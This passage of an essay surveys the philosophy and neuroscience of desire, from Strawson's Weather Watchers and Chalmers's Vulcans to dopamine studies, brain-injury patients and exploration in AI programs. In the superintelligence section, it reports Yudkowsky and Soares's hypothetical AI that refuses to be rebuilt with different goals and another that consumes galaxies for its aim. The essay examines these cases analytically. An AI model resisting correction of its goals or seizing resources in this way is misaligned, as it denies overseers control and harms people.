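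Strawson invented the Weather Watchers to show that desire doesn't require any disposition to act. They are intelligent creatures, rooted to one spot on their planet, who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions and beliefs. They hope for sun, and rain disappoints them. But they have no muscles or other means of acting, and nothing they think or feel has any observable effect. If they want the sun to come out, as they certainly seem to, then wanting can't just be a disposition to act.

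Defenders of the action theory can say that a Weather Watcher still has a hidden disposition to act, because it would try to bring out the sun if it came to believe it could. In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) sets out this objection and endorses Strawson's answer that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning something into an agent. Milligan says he is disposed to applaud at the end of Wagner's *Tristan and Isolde*. A heap of the same chemicals that make up his body would also applaud if someone first arranged them into a person like him, but nobody would say the heap has a disposition to applaud.

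Milligan adds a more ordinary example. A man's best friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man has no interest in the planet, but he wants his friend to be right, so he wants the substance to be water. He can't change what the substance is, and he may not feel frustrated by that. Milligan thinks this is a real desire because the man takes his friend's success seriously.

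An action theorist could also reply that a Weather Watcher may still act in its mind. Strawson and Milligan mean public behaviour by "action", but a Weather Watcher might turn its attention to a patch of blue sky or try to work out when the rain will stop, and its wish for sun could explain why it does so.

Roughley accepts that the Weather Watchers refute the action theory, but he turns the example against Strawson, who warns philosophers not to generalise from human desires because they usually lead to action. Human desires usually involve pleasure as well, so Roughley removes the pleasure too. His Disaffected Weather Watchers still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, but feel nothing either way. For Roughley, the core of wanting is an attitude that one could express as "Let it be the case that the sun shines". He concedes people might not call this wanting in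 the everyday sense. He also thinks a creature needs beliefs to have this attitude, because it must have some idea of what it is for things to be the case.

Unlike the machine in the passivity argument, Strawson's creatures feel a great deal, yet they do nothing. If such creatures are possible, feeling isn't enough to make a mind active.

### The Vulcans

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher of mind, describes creatures that pursue goals without pleasure or suffering. He calls them philosophical Vulcans, after the species in *Star Trek*, though the television Vulcans do have feelings, which they control. Chalmers's Vulcans consciously see, think and act, but no experience is ever pleasant or unpleasant for them. They won't eat good food for enjoyment, but they may still work to advance science or help the people around them because they judge these goals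 important. Chalmers mainly asks whether such beings matter morally, and he thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive.

No known person is a Vulcan, a being with no positive or negative feelings. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, can't feel pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive feelings.

Some critics say that Vulcans are impossible because every conscious state feels at least slightly good or bad. Chalmers answers that much ordinary seeing and thinking seems neutral, and that it is hard to deny that a scale from negative to positive has a middle. A more serious objection is that nothing would motivate Vulcans. Chalmers replies that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure, but this is weaker evidence than he suggests. A man who feels nothing while renewing his passport may be doing it for a holiday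 he looks forward to, so his feelings could still be motivating him. Chalmers also appeals to research that separates wanting from liking in the brain, which would support him better if it holds up.

Smithies denies that Vulcans have desires. They judge that science is valuable, but he argues that a judgement can't be the ultimate source of a reason to act. It justifies nothing unless something supports it, and then the reason comes from that support. He thinks only pleasure can end this regress. Chalmers replies that the same argument would threaten mathematics, where people also have to start from something they don't derive from anything else. They disagree about whether Vulcans have good reasons and whether anything can be good *for* them, but Smithies grants that people can imagine Vulcans whose motives make them behave just as humans do.

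He also imagines a conscious creature called the Blob, which drifts along the ocean floor, notices red things and is indifferent to them and to its own survival. The Blob is as passive as the machine in Marsh's essay. It also counts as a Vulcan, since it is conscious and feels no pleasure or displeasure. Their shared lack of feeling can't explain why a Vulcan scientist would be busy all day while the Blob does nothing. The scientist has something the Blob lacks that makes it pursue results.

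Chalmers doesn't explain where the scientist's goals come from. He could say the scientist has built-in motives without feelings, which Hume's five steps don't rule out. But he says the Vulcans act because they judge their goals important, which suggests that a judgement can move someone on its own. Hume's critics have defended that idea for more than two centuries.

### Whether reason can supply a motive

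*A Defence of a Humean View of Motivation* describes the Kantian view as holding that some motives, including moral and prudential ones, originate in beliefs alone. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that a desire can result from recognising a reason. Suppose a woman knows that she will need to speak Italian next month. That gives her a reason to start learning now, even if she has no urge to. If she starts, people can truthfully say that she wanted to learn, but she wanted to because she saw the reason.

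Christine Korsgaard, in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), questioned the first step of Hume's argument, the assumption that reason only compares ideas and discovers facts. Hume concludes from this that reason can't move anyone. But if there are also rational principles about what to do, a rational person is someone those principles can move. People can fail to take the means to their own ends through weakness or depression, so Korsgaard thinks that taking them already shows reason guiding action. Hume would have to show that there are no rational principles about what to do, and his examples of merchants and sums don't show that.

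Humeans reply that beliefs have the wrong direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so it is hard to see how it could motivate anyone to change the world. David Lewis used decision theory to argue against a simple version of the rival view. Suppose that how much a rational woman wants to go to a meeting, $V(A)$, always equals her confidence that going would be good, $P(G)$. Assuming that she will go shouldn't change how desirable going is, so it shouldn't change her confidence in $G$ either, and $P(G \mid A) = P(G)$. Now suppose she learns only that *either she will go or going would be good*. This raises $P(G)$, unless she was already certain. But it doesn't change $P(G \mid A)$, because $A$ already implies what she learned. The two probabilities are no longer equal, so the proposed equation fails. Other philosophers have answered with different equations, or denied that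 decision theory measures the right things, so Lewis's result refutes this formula more clearly than it refutes Kant's view.

If the Kantians are right, an unfeeling intellect might work out that it ought to keep its promises, and keep them for that reason. The passivity argument would then fail even if every ordinary desire were a feeling. But Kant's own support for this view is uncertain. Chalmers quotes a passage from Kant's lectures on metaphysics which says that rational beings with no capacity for pleasure or displeasure, however much they knew, "would cognize all objects without being moved by them". In his ethics, Kant held that human beings act morally out of respect for the moral law, which he described as a feeling that reason itself produces. An intellect that couldn't have even that feeling might know its duty and not act on it.

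### What Hume's argument does establish

The philosopher Baggini and the journalist Jenkins debated Hume's claim in *Prospect* magazine. Jenkins argued that reason helps people choose their goals as well as how to reach them. Baggini answered that there is "no logical reason to study logic", and that psychopaths can still reason though they have lost their feeling. His example supports Hume's view that argument alone won't make someone care about others. It doesn't support the passivity argument, because psychopaths have some feelings and often pursue what they want very actively.

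Part of Hume's case survives the objections. A machine could know every fact about the world and every consequence of its possible actions, and still not prefer one consequence to another. Korsgaard can agree, because she thinks reason includes principles about what to do as well as the discovery of facts and means. If intelligence is only skill at discovering facts and means, it does not by itself supply a final goal. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, depends on a similar separation between intelligence and goals.

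This part of Hume's case doesn't require the goal to come from a feeling. Humans get some of their goals from instincts, and a machine might get one from its designers or its training. A machine with a final goal, even a calm one, would have a use for everything it learned about causes and effects.

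## What brains show about wanting, liking and loss of initiative

Some theories of desire depend on facts about the brain. Schroeder ties desire to the dopamine system, Chalmers's view requires wanting to be separable from pleasure, and Marsh thinks certain circuits move people by giving them a felt pull toward things. Neuroscientists can test some of these ideas by removing or boosting one part of an animal's motivation and seeing what changes. They also learn from people who lose their drive after a brain injury and can describe the experience.

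### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal each other, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, tested this by watching rats' faces. Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats do much the same. If dopamine produced the pleasure, rats on a drug that blocks it should have licked their lips less. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that, to their surprise, the drug made no difference.

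A more drastic experiment supported the same conclusion. Berridge and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions where it normally acts. The rats never ate, drank or went after any other reward on their own, but they still licked their lips as usual when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. They could also still learn to dislike the sweet taste, and after that training they gaped when they tasted it.

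Mice that cannot make dopamine have much the same problem. The geneticist Richard Palmiter and his colleagues at the University of Washington engineered such mice in the 1990s. The mice hardly move, and they starve within a few weeks of birth unless they get L-dopa, a drug that the brain turns into dopamine. In 2005 Siobhan Robinson, Palmiter and two co-authors tested some of them in a T-shaped maze containing food. They gave some of the mice caffeine, which made them more active without restoring their dopamine, and compared them with mice on L-dopa. They concluded that mice need dopamine to seek a reward, but not to like it or learn about it.

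This is awkward for Schroeder's learning theory of desire. The mice learned about food without the dopamine signal but lost the tendency to go and get it. He could answer that they learned in some other way, but dopamine now looks more closely tied to action than his theory suggests.

Boosting dopamine makes rats pursue food harder or eat more of it, but their faces give no sign that they like it more. People given drugs that lower dopamine report wanting rewards less but liking them as much as before. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells, may be apathetic about rewards in general but still give a chocolate milkshake a normal rating.

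Some researchers still connect dopamine with feeling good. In *Dopamine in the Brain*, Blum, Thanos and colleagues (2015) discuss a finding that L-dopa did not improve healthy volunteers' mood. They object that the drug may have changed the volunteers' dopamine too little to show whether dopamine affects mood. That could explain the volunteers' unchanged mood, but not why rats with almost no dopamine kept licking their lips.

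Dopamine produces what Robinson and Berridge call *incentive salience*, or "wanting" in quotation marks, which is a pull toward a reward or something that predicts one. It is narrower than wanting in the everyday sense. A man may sincerely want to give up heroin and still "want" it when he passes the house where he used to buy it. According to their theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to reminders of the drug for months or years. These people crave the drug more and more but enjoy it no more than before, and sometimes less. Many people are not vulnerable in this way, and only 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted.

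Like Marsh's depressed patients, the rats did nothing, but judging by their faces, sugar still seemed to please them. A capacity for pleasure is therefore not enough to make an animal act. The experiments also give Chalmers some support, because they show that wanting and liking are separable. But he needs a creature that wants things without ever having felt pleasure, and none of these experiments had one.

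A craving is also a feeling, so wanting without pleasure could still be conscious. The best evidence that wanting can be unconscious is an experiment by the drug researcher Marian Fischman, which Robinson and Berridge describe. Cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine so low that the users felt nothing and their hearts showed no response. They said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users did the same for a dose of morphine that they thought was a placebo. In another experiment, happy or angry faces flashed too fast for people to see changed how much they wanted a drink, though they noticed no change in how they felt.

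Robinson and Berridge conclude that people can "want" something without consciously desiring it or feeling any conscious pleasure. The experiments show that something people don't feel can sway a choice. But the cocaine users were awake, knew that they might get cocaine and presumably hoped for some, so conscious desire may have brought them to the buttons in the first place. People also sometimes fail to notice or report a faint feeling.

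### Working to find things out

Animals will work just to look around. *Seeking motivation and reward* (Kesner, Calva and Ikemoto, 2022) describes rodents that learned a task for the chance to explore a place with no food or water, and monkeys in a closed chamber that learned one for a view of their surroundings. Rats and mice will press a lever that only switches on a light for a moment. The psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues let rats wander through a maze that contained no reward. When the experimenters later put food in it, the rats found their way efficiently, so they must have already learned the layout.

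The interest fades with familiarity, but it comes back. Rats that spent half an hour a day in a box 40 centimetres square explored it less after the first few days, but still looked around at the start of every session. Kesner and colleagues suggest that animals want to investigate because their surroundings differ, or might differ, from what they expect.

These animals find exploring rewarding as Kesner and colleagues define reward, which is anything that makes an animal approach and keeps it doing so. Their definition deliberately leaves out feeling. It also makes exploration rewarding almost by definition, so it is more informative to ask whether the brain treats information as it treats food. To some extent it does. *To know or not to know*, a review of research on curiosity in animals, reports that dopamine neurons known to represent the value of food and water also represent the value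 of information.

Information still differs from food as a reward, because people who enjoy a meal will want it again but don't want to be told a football score they already know. In *How Curiosity Enhances Hippocampus-Dependent Memory*, Gruber and Ranganath (2019) think that curiosity is partly distinct from other reward-seeking for this reason. They add that offering people a reward can weaken their curiosity.

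People will also seek information that they expect to dislike. In one experiment that Gruber and Ranganath mention, people risked an electric shock to learn how a magic trick worked. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* gives the example of someone who has just bought a house and keeps checking the prices of others in the area, at the risk of regret. The paper describes growing agreement that curiosity has incentive salience, as food and money do. If so, the house buyer "wants" the prices much as an addict "wants" a drug they no longer enjoy.

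Until 2020, most evidence linking dopamine to information-seeking in humans was correlational. Vellani, de Vries and colleagues (2020), in *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, then gave 248 people either 150 milligrams of L-dopa or a placebo in a double-blind trial. Of these, 232 finished the task, 116 in each group. At the start of each of four blocks, participants got £5 each to invest in two of five stocks in a simulated market. On each of the 50 trials in a block, they saw whether the overall market was rising or falling, and could then bid up to 99 pence either to see the value of their own portfolio or to avoid seeing it. The information was useless, because they could not change their investments.

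On average, people on L-dopa paid to see their portfolio in about 73 of 200 trials, and people on the placebo in about 71, so dopamine didn't simply make people want more information. The average bids were 16 pence on L-dopa and 18 pence on the placebo. The drug did change how good and bad news affected the bids. People on the placebo bid more to look when the market was rising, as investors tend to do in real life. On L-dopa this preference was no longer clear, because those people also bid more as their likely losses grew. The two groups had the same expectations about their stocks, so the drug hadn't just made people optimistic.

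The result links dopamine to how much the prospect of good or bad news affects people's wish to know, which is a limited link to reward. The evidence is not very strong, since a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about three times in a hundred. *Active information sampling in health and disease* reports that other drugs that raise or lower dopamine have generally made no significant difference to how much information people gather. A questionnaire about states such as drowsiness and excitement found no difference between the groups, but it didn't measure how curious they felt, so the experiment can't show whether a feeling of curiosity played any part.

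A circuit through the *zona incerta*, a small region beneath the thalamus, seems more specific to novelty. *A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior* (Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues, 2021) found that certain neurons there are essential for a mouse's decision to investigate an object or another mouse. Input from the frontal cortex signals to these neurons that exploration is starting, and how strongly they respond depends on how motivated the mouse is to investigate. When they become more active, they reduce activity in the periaqueductal grey, and the mouse investigates more thoroughly.

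Monkeys have a similar system. *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, by Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues, describes an experiment in which monkeys could look at a familiar object to make a new one appear, which earned them nothing. Many neurons in the zona incerta became active when a monkey expected something new, before it moved its eyes. When the researchers inactivated the region, the monkeys sought novelty less. Many of the dopamine neurons usually associated with reward-seeking did not seem to regulate this behaviour.

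This suggests that novelty-seeking doesn't depend entirely on the usual reward system. But the zona incerta is still connected to reward in the broad sense. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* describes mice that poked their noses into a hole more often when doing so activated neurons of this general kind, and that preferred the side of the cage where these neurons were activated. These studies explain how a brain can push an animal to investigate something, but they don't show what the animals felt, if anything, because the explanation works equally well whether or not the push is conscious.

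### Elliot

Elliot, the patient Marsh begins with, seems to show more directly that people need emotion to choose. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described him in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot had been a good husband and a successful employee until he developed a brain tumour the size of a small orange. Surgeons removed it along with damaged tissue from the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*.

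Afterwards his intelligence was well above average and his memory was fine. But he needed prompting to get up and go to work, where he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort some papers by date or by size. He lost his job, went into business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. His marriage ended, and so did a second one that his family had warned him against. In the laboratory he could think of plenty of ways to handle a social problem and predict how each would turn out, but he said he still wouldn't know what to do. He talked about his misfortunes calmly, and told Damasio that things that used to move him no longer did.

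To explain cases like this, Damasio proposed the *somatic marker hypothesis*. Suppose a woman considers lending money to a friend who has let her down before. The hypothesis goes like this:

1. Her earlier experience linked this sort of situation with a bodily reaction, such as a knot in the stomach.
2. As she thinks about the loan, her ventromedial prefrontal cortex brings back the reaction, or prompts the brain to simulate it without involving the body.
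3. The reaction marks the loan as a bad idea, so she drops it or treats it with caution before working out all the consequences.
4. Without such markers she would have to compare every option by reasoning alone, which could take forever or go badly wrong.

Damasio's group tested the idea with a card game, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. Players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry heavy losses, so the player loses $250 overall for every ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card but gain the player $250 overall for every ten. Healthy people gradually move to the $50 decks, whereas patients with ventromedial damage keep going back to the $100 decks. In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, even before they could say what was wrong with it. The patients didn't, and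 some of them kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which ones were bad.

Later researchers raised several problems. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked players more detailed questions and found that most could say which decks were better by the time they were playing well, so they may not have needed unconscious hints from the body. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks pay well at first, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came sooner, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. The patients may have struggled with the original game because they were slow to change their minds.

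The sweating is hard to interpret. Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the game so that the good decks had the bigger wins and losses, and players then sweated more before choosing from those decks. They may have been reacting to the size of the stakes. People with pure autonomic failure, a disease that stops most of these bodily reactions, play the game normally. Damasio can answer that their brains simulate the reactions, but then it is hard to say what evidence from the body would count against his hypothesis.

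Even if Damasio is right, Elliot is a poor model for a machine that does nothing. He seems to have lost much of his ability to judge what was worth doing, and he dithered over his papers, but he also started a business and married again. Damasio also thought that somatic markers can guide people without their noticing, so his hypothesis doesn't imply that a choice needs a conscious feeling.

### People who act only when prompted

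Patients with *loss of psychic self-activation* come much closer to Marsh's bedbound machine. They may sit for hours without speaking or moving, and if someone asks what they are thinking about, they say their mind is empty. They can often do things when someone tells them to, but they stop when the prompting stops.

Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues followed one such patient for three years (*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, 2019). LD was a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation collapsed after a heroin overdose. After 15 days in a coma, he talked or started an activity only when someone stimulated him. He knew he was ill but didn't complain. He told doctors he had no emotions but might have some in an exceptionally intense situation. They never managed to provoke any. His voice was so faint and rushed that people could hardly understand him, but he could speak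 up for a while when asked.

Brain scans showed damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select and start actions. The worst of it was in the upper front part of the putamen. There was less in the neighbouring caudate nucleus, and most of the ventral striatum, a lower region that many researchers associate with motivation, had survived. Some of his test scores were as follows:

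| Test | Healthy average | 4 months | 15 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Mental State Examination (a general screening test) | 28 | 16 | 22 | 20 |
| Raven's matrices (finding the rule in a pattern) | 100 | not tested | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal IQ | 100 | not tested | 79 | 84 |
| Naming words that begin with a given letter | 16 | not tested | 3 | 9 |
| Recalling a word list after a delay | 14 | not tested | 5 | 3 |

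L-dopa made no visible difference to LD even at 750 milligrams a day, perhaps because he had lost some of the tissue that dopamine acts on. But by the third year he was choosing films to watch and going shopping regularly. He said he had more feelings and thoughts and was dreaming again. His scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive had improved by about 75% since the fifteenth month. His memory and planning remained poor, and he still depended on other people for anything complicated.

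LD's case gives the passivity argument some support. At 15 months he was as good as the average person at finding the rule in a pattern when someone put the pattern in front of him, but he still hardly did anything on his own. When his drive came back, his score on that test was slightly lower. Intelligence of that kind evidently doesn't produce initiative. Riveros and colleagues also cite a patient with damage lower in the basal ganglia who had a behavioural disorder but planned normally, and one with damage higher up who planned badly but kept his initiative.

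LD lost his feelings and his drive together and recovered them together, so his case can't show that he was inactive because he felt nothing. His drive might have depended on his feelings, his feelings might have depended on his drive, or both might have depended on the same damaged circuit.

Other patients can have feelings, and even plans, but lack whatever turns them into action. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* (Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens, 2020) describes people with a condition called adynamia, who often know what they want to do and talk about their plans but can't get themselves to start. A patient may say that she would like to ring her sister and then sit beside the telephone all afternoon. The review also describes people with damage to the sides of the frontal lobes who were more apathetic than people with damage nearer the middle,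 though they could still feel and report negative emotions.

### Whether the feeling does any work

Gaurav Suri, a computational neuroscientist, thinks conscious feelings may not cause motivated action at all. In his 2026 essay for IAI, he gives the example of *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons that is more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food when it is hungry. Suri allows that the worm may have some faint experience, but he finds it hard to believe that it feels anything like what people mean by motivation. He suggests that in humans a single brain process produces both the action and the feeling, and that people mistake the feeling for the cause because it so often accompanies the action. If so, engineers could build a motivated machine without giving it feelings.

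*When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain* (Brown and Birch, 2025) discusses a similar point about the worm. Many researchers take it as a sign of pain when an animal weighs a reward against the risk of injury, but critics reply that the worm does this with a mechanism that is probably too simple for conscious experience. Even if some trade-offs don't require feelings, humans may still use feelings to make theirs, because different species can do the same thing by different mechanisms.

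Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025), in *The value of consciousness*, had already defended the more intuitive view. They think that feelings evolved as rough signals of what is good or bad for an animal. An animal can't calculate its chances of survival, but hunger feels bad, which signals that something is wrong and motivates the animal to eat. They cite people with *pain asymbolia*, who can say where they have been hurt but don't mind, and who don't try to protect themselves even from things that could do them lasting harm. Moncoucy and her colleagues infer that the unpleasantness of pain is what makes people look after their bodies.

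Suri could accept everything Moncoucy and colleagues report about these patients. In asymbolia, brain damage disrupts the processing of signals about how bad an injury is. If that processing produces both the unpleasantness and the self-protection, people who lose it will lose both, whether or not one causes the other. Moncoucy and colleagues concede that an unfelt process could in principle serve the same function, though they think this would have required a different evolutionary history. That is less of an obstacle for a machine, which has a different history anyway. They still doubt that a language model or a simple reinforcement learning program cares about anything.

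The neuropsychologist Mark Solms goes further in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, asking how the arousal of feeling could go on without being felt. If "arousal of feeling" just means having a conscious feeling, it couldn't. But something guided the choices of the cocaine users who favoured one button without noticing any effect, and guiding choices is part of what feelings do.

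Feelings may also matter for some actions and not for others. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away before it hurts, so the pain can't have caused the movement. *The causal efficacy of consciousness* accepts that neural processes alone cause whatever happens before a pain or along with it, but argues that the pain can affect some of what comes later. It might, for example, make her more careful the next time she cooks. Palmisano and colleagues likewise suggest that damage to the insula, a region that tracks the state of the body, may reduce motivation by making people unaware of their motivational feelings. But such damage presumably also disrupts the bodily information itself, so the loss of awareness may not be what reduces their motivation.

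Lesions can almost never show whether a conscious feeling drives action. An injury that destroys the machinery that values outcomes or starts actions stops the person or animal from acting, but it also removes any feeling that depended on that machinery. To show that the feeling was driving action, researchers would need to find someone who had lost the feeling while the machinery kept running, and who then sat still. Fischman's experiment comes closest to that test so far, though it covered only a choice between two buttons, and her volunteers kept pressing.

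## How machines explore by calculation or by built-in reward

Brain injuries rarely separate a feeling from the brain processes that accompany it, so they can't settle whether exploration needs the feeling. Programs that explore are easier to study in one respect, because engineers know which rules and rewards they built in. Some programs explore because they calculate that information will help them get something else, and others because a designer rewards them for finding something new. Neither method has a step that requires the program to feel anything, though that alone doesn't prove that it feels nothing.

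### What information is worth

The *value of information* is how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before it chooses. Suppose a gambler stands in front of two levers. The first always pays 50. She has never tried the second, but she knows there is a 0.3 chance that it always pays 100 and a 0.7 chance that it always pays 20. One pull of the second lever therefore pays 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 on average.

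With one pull left, she should take the known lever, because 50 is more than 44 and she would have no chance to use what she learned. With ten pulls left, the known lever would give her 500 in total. If she tests the unknown one first, she can expect more:

1. The first pull brings 44 on average.
2. She now knows which kind of lever it is. If it paid 100, she stays with it. If it paid 20, she goes back to the lever that pays 50.
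3. Each of the nine remaining pulls is therefore worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65 on average.
4. The total is 44 + 9 × 65 = 629.

Testing the second lever earns her 129 more on average, even though there is a 70% chance that the test will cost her 30 and she will never pull that lever again. Testing is still better with only two pulls left, when its expected total is 44 + 65 = 109, compared with 100 for staying with the first lever. If a mechanic could tell her what the second lever pays before she started her ten pulls, she could expect 650. That is 21 more than she can expect from testing, so she should pay up to 21 for the information.

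This is a simple case of *exploration versus exploitation*. An agent with limited time has to divide that time between trying unfamiliar options and using the best one it has found.

The gambler has reason to explore only because she cares about the payoff. If money meant nothing to her, she would have no reason to prefer 629 to 500. If the known lever paid 100, she would have no reason to test the other one, because no result could make switching worthwhile. A program that compares the two totals will pull the unknown lever without any interest in levers, much as the bored detective questions a witness for his fee.

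The program does need something that plays the part of caring about the payoff, and a defender of the passivity argument can say that this role requires feeling. But once the program has a goal, it doesn't also need curiosity to explore.

### A superintelligence without curiosity

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply this idea to superintelligence in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are answering people who expect a superintelligence to be benign because it would share human emotions, but their argument also counts against the view that it would be passive. They agree that a mind with no interest in learning would do badly, and might even die because it hadn't learned some important fact, but they deny that a mind has to enjoy discovery in order to seek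 knowledge.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind without an instinct for curiosity could still learn to investigate surprises. They are replying to the objection that nobody can calculate the value of a surprise, such as treasure that someone finds by digging at an odd patch of dirt out of curiosity. They say that evolution shaped human instincts about what to investigate according to what tended to be useful. People get very curious about a squawking noise in the bathroom, but not about still having hands when they wake up. A mind without the instinct could notice that odd things sometimes turn out to matter. It could then decide to check every strange noise, and to check discoloured ground when that took little effort. It could also improve this policy much faster than evolution can. They add that human curiosity doesn't set a very high standard. For a long time people were happy to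 explain lightning by saying that Thor was angry, and many students find the real explanation boring although it is more useful.

They also doubt that such a mind would choose to give itself curiosity. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It might correctly predict that if it rebuilt itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and never want to change back. But it would also predict fewer cubes, so it would refuse, just as a person would refuse a pill that made her care about nothing but cubes. Adding a pleasant feeling to useful investigation would seem as pointless to it as giving people a drug that made them love opening car doors, which wouldn't make them better at buying groceries.

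Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is the least convincing part of their case, because an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have the same reason to keep its curiosity as the AI that wants cubes has to keep wanting them. They partly allow for this in a footnote that limits the prediction to AIs that don't prefer to do things in an emotional way. They also accept that an AI rewarded early on for random exploring might develop its own instincts about information, though they doubt these would look much like human curiosity.

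In their cheesecake example, a superintelligence explores without curiosity. It controls a billion galaxies and wants only to eat tasty cheesecake, but can't work out in advance which kind is tastiest. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind once. When it no longer expected to find a noticeably better kind, it would turn the other galaxies into the best one it had found and eat that until the end of time. It would know that this would bore a human, but it wouldn't care.

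The eater explores actively for the first million years, then stops because it no longer expects to learn anything that would change what it does. A curious mind might go on trying new recipes. The example assumes that the eater's tastes never change. If they did, or if something might threaten its supply, it would have a reason to start exploring again.

### Emotions as shortcuts

The gambler can do her sums because she has only two levers and knows what each might pay. Real decisions are much harder. Someone whose plans depend on just twenty yes-or-no questions already faces more than a million possible combinations of answers. Claudius Gros, a theoretical physicist at Goethe University Frankfurt, thinks that this is why an advanced mind needs emotions. His argument in *Emotional control* (2011) goes roughly like this:

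1. At any moment an advanced mind could do a huge number of things, and it has to pick one. Gros calls this the motivational problem.
2. In principle it could work out which action would best serve some overall goal in the long run.
3. In practice it can't. It knows very little about the present and future state of the world, and the computing needed for prediction grows too fast. Time and computing power will be scarce however much of them it has.
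4. It therefore needs a cheap way of evaluating its options that works for all kinds of activity.
5. In humans and other animals, emotions do this job.
6. So an advanced AI will probably need emotions too.

Gros connects emotions with dopamine, serotonin and similar chemicals, which change how large parts of the brain operate. These chemicals can put an animal into a focused mood, in which it exploits what it knows, or a curious, easily distracted one, in which it explores. Emotions also affect people's goals. For example, a man may want to beat his friend at chess but let his small daughter win without her noticing.

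Gros finds it implausible that a hyper-intelligent robot would wait "emotionless in its corner" until its boss called. He and Marsh both think an advanced mind needs emotion to set its own goals. Marsh expects machines to lack emotions and stay passive, while Gros expects advanced machines to have emotions and act. In slides titled *Transhuman intelligences will be hyperemotional*, Gros says their emotions would be more sophisticated than ours, though not more intense.

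*Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences* (Gros, 2021) describes how to build a simple version. A program chooses which game to play next and rates every finished game as satisfying, challenging or boring. A game might count as boring if the program's estimated chance of winning stayed above 70% throughout. The program also has a "character", the mix of experiences it should aim for.

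Suppose the program's target is 50% satisfying, 30% challenging and 20% boring. If Go has been 40% satisfying, 50% challenging and 10% boring, and chess has been 60% satisfying, 10% challenging and 30% boring, the program can hit its target by playing each game half the time. After a run of weak opponents, its games will have been more boring than the target, and the difference acts as a drive to play more Go.

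Boredom in this program is just a number. Gros thinks artificial emotions would match human ones in function but not necessarily in how they feel, and in 2011 he set aside the question of where emotional experience comes from. He is therefore arguing for functional emotions, which would not be enough for a machine to want something if wanting has to be conscious.

Chess programs can't follow every possible line of play to the end of the game, so they need a shortcut. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) explains that they look some moves ahead and then use an evaluation function, which scores how good each position is. Alan Turing proposed a design of this kind in 1952, and Deep Blue used one when it beat Kasparov in 1997. Hardly anyone thinks Deep Blue had feelings about its positions. Gros could answer that its scores applied only to chess, whereas boredom can apply to anything. But a program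 wouldn't obviously start to feel its scores just because they applied to more activities.

Gros separately argues that feeling emotions makes people aware of what is driving them and lets them control it. He thinks a creature with unfelt drives would go for food when it was hungry, unable to hold back. Courts may hold a drunk person less responsible because drunkenness weakens this control. The need for control could be why feelings evolved. But a program can look up its own boredom score and overrule it, so it could have this control without feelings, unless looking up the score is itself a way of feeling bored.

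The argument from limited computing power is also a weaker objection to Yudkowsky and Soares than it might seem. It rules out exact calculation, but a machine that always checks a strange noise is already following a rule of thumb. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Gros mostly about whether to call such rules emotions and how closely the rules would resemble human emotions. Gros supports his view by noting that more intelligent animals seem to have more varied emotions. But these animals all inherited their nervous systems from related ancestors, so a machine might work differently.

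### Rewards for surprise

Engineers can also reward a program for novelty directly, without having it estimate what the information is worth. This is useful when other rewards are rare. A program that earns a point only when it reaches the end of a maze may wander for a very long time before it has anything to learn from. An *intrinsic reward*, which is a reward for novelty, surprise or learning, lets the program learn along the way.

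Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded a program for failing to predict the results of its own actions. At each step:

1. One network turns the current screen of a video game, $s_t$, into a list of numbers called features, $\phi(s_t)$.
2. The program chooses an action, and a second network predicts the features of the next screen.
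3. The next screen appears, and the first network calculates its actual features.
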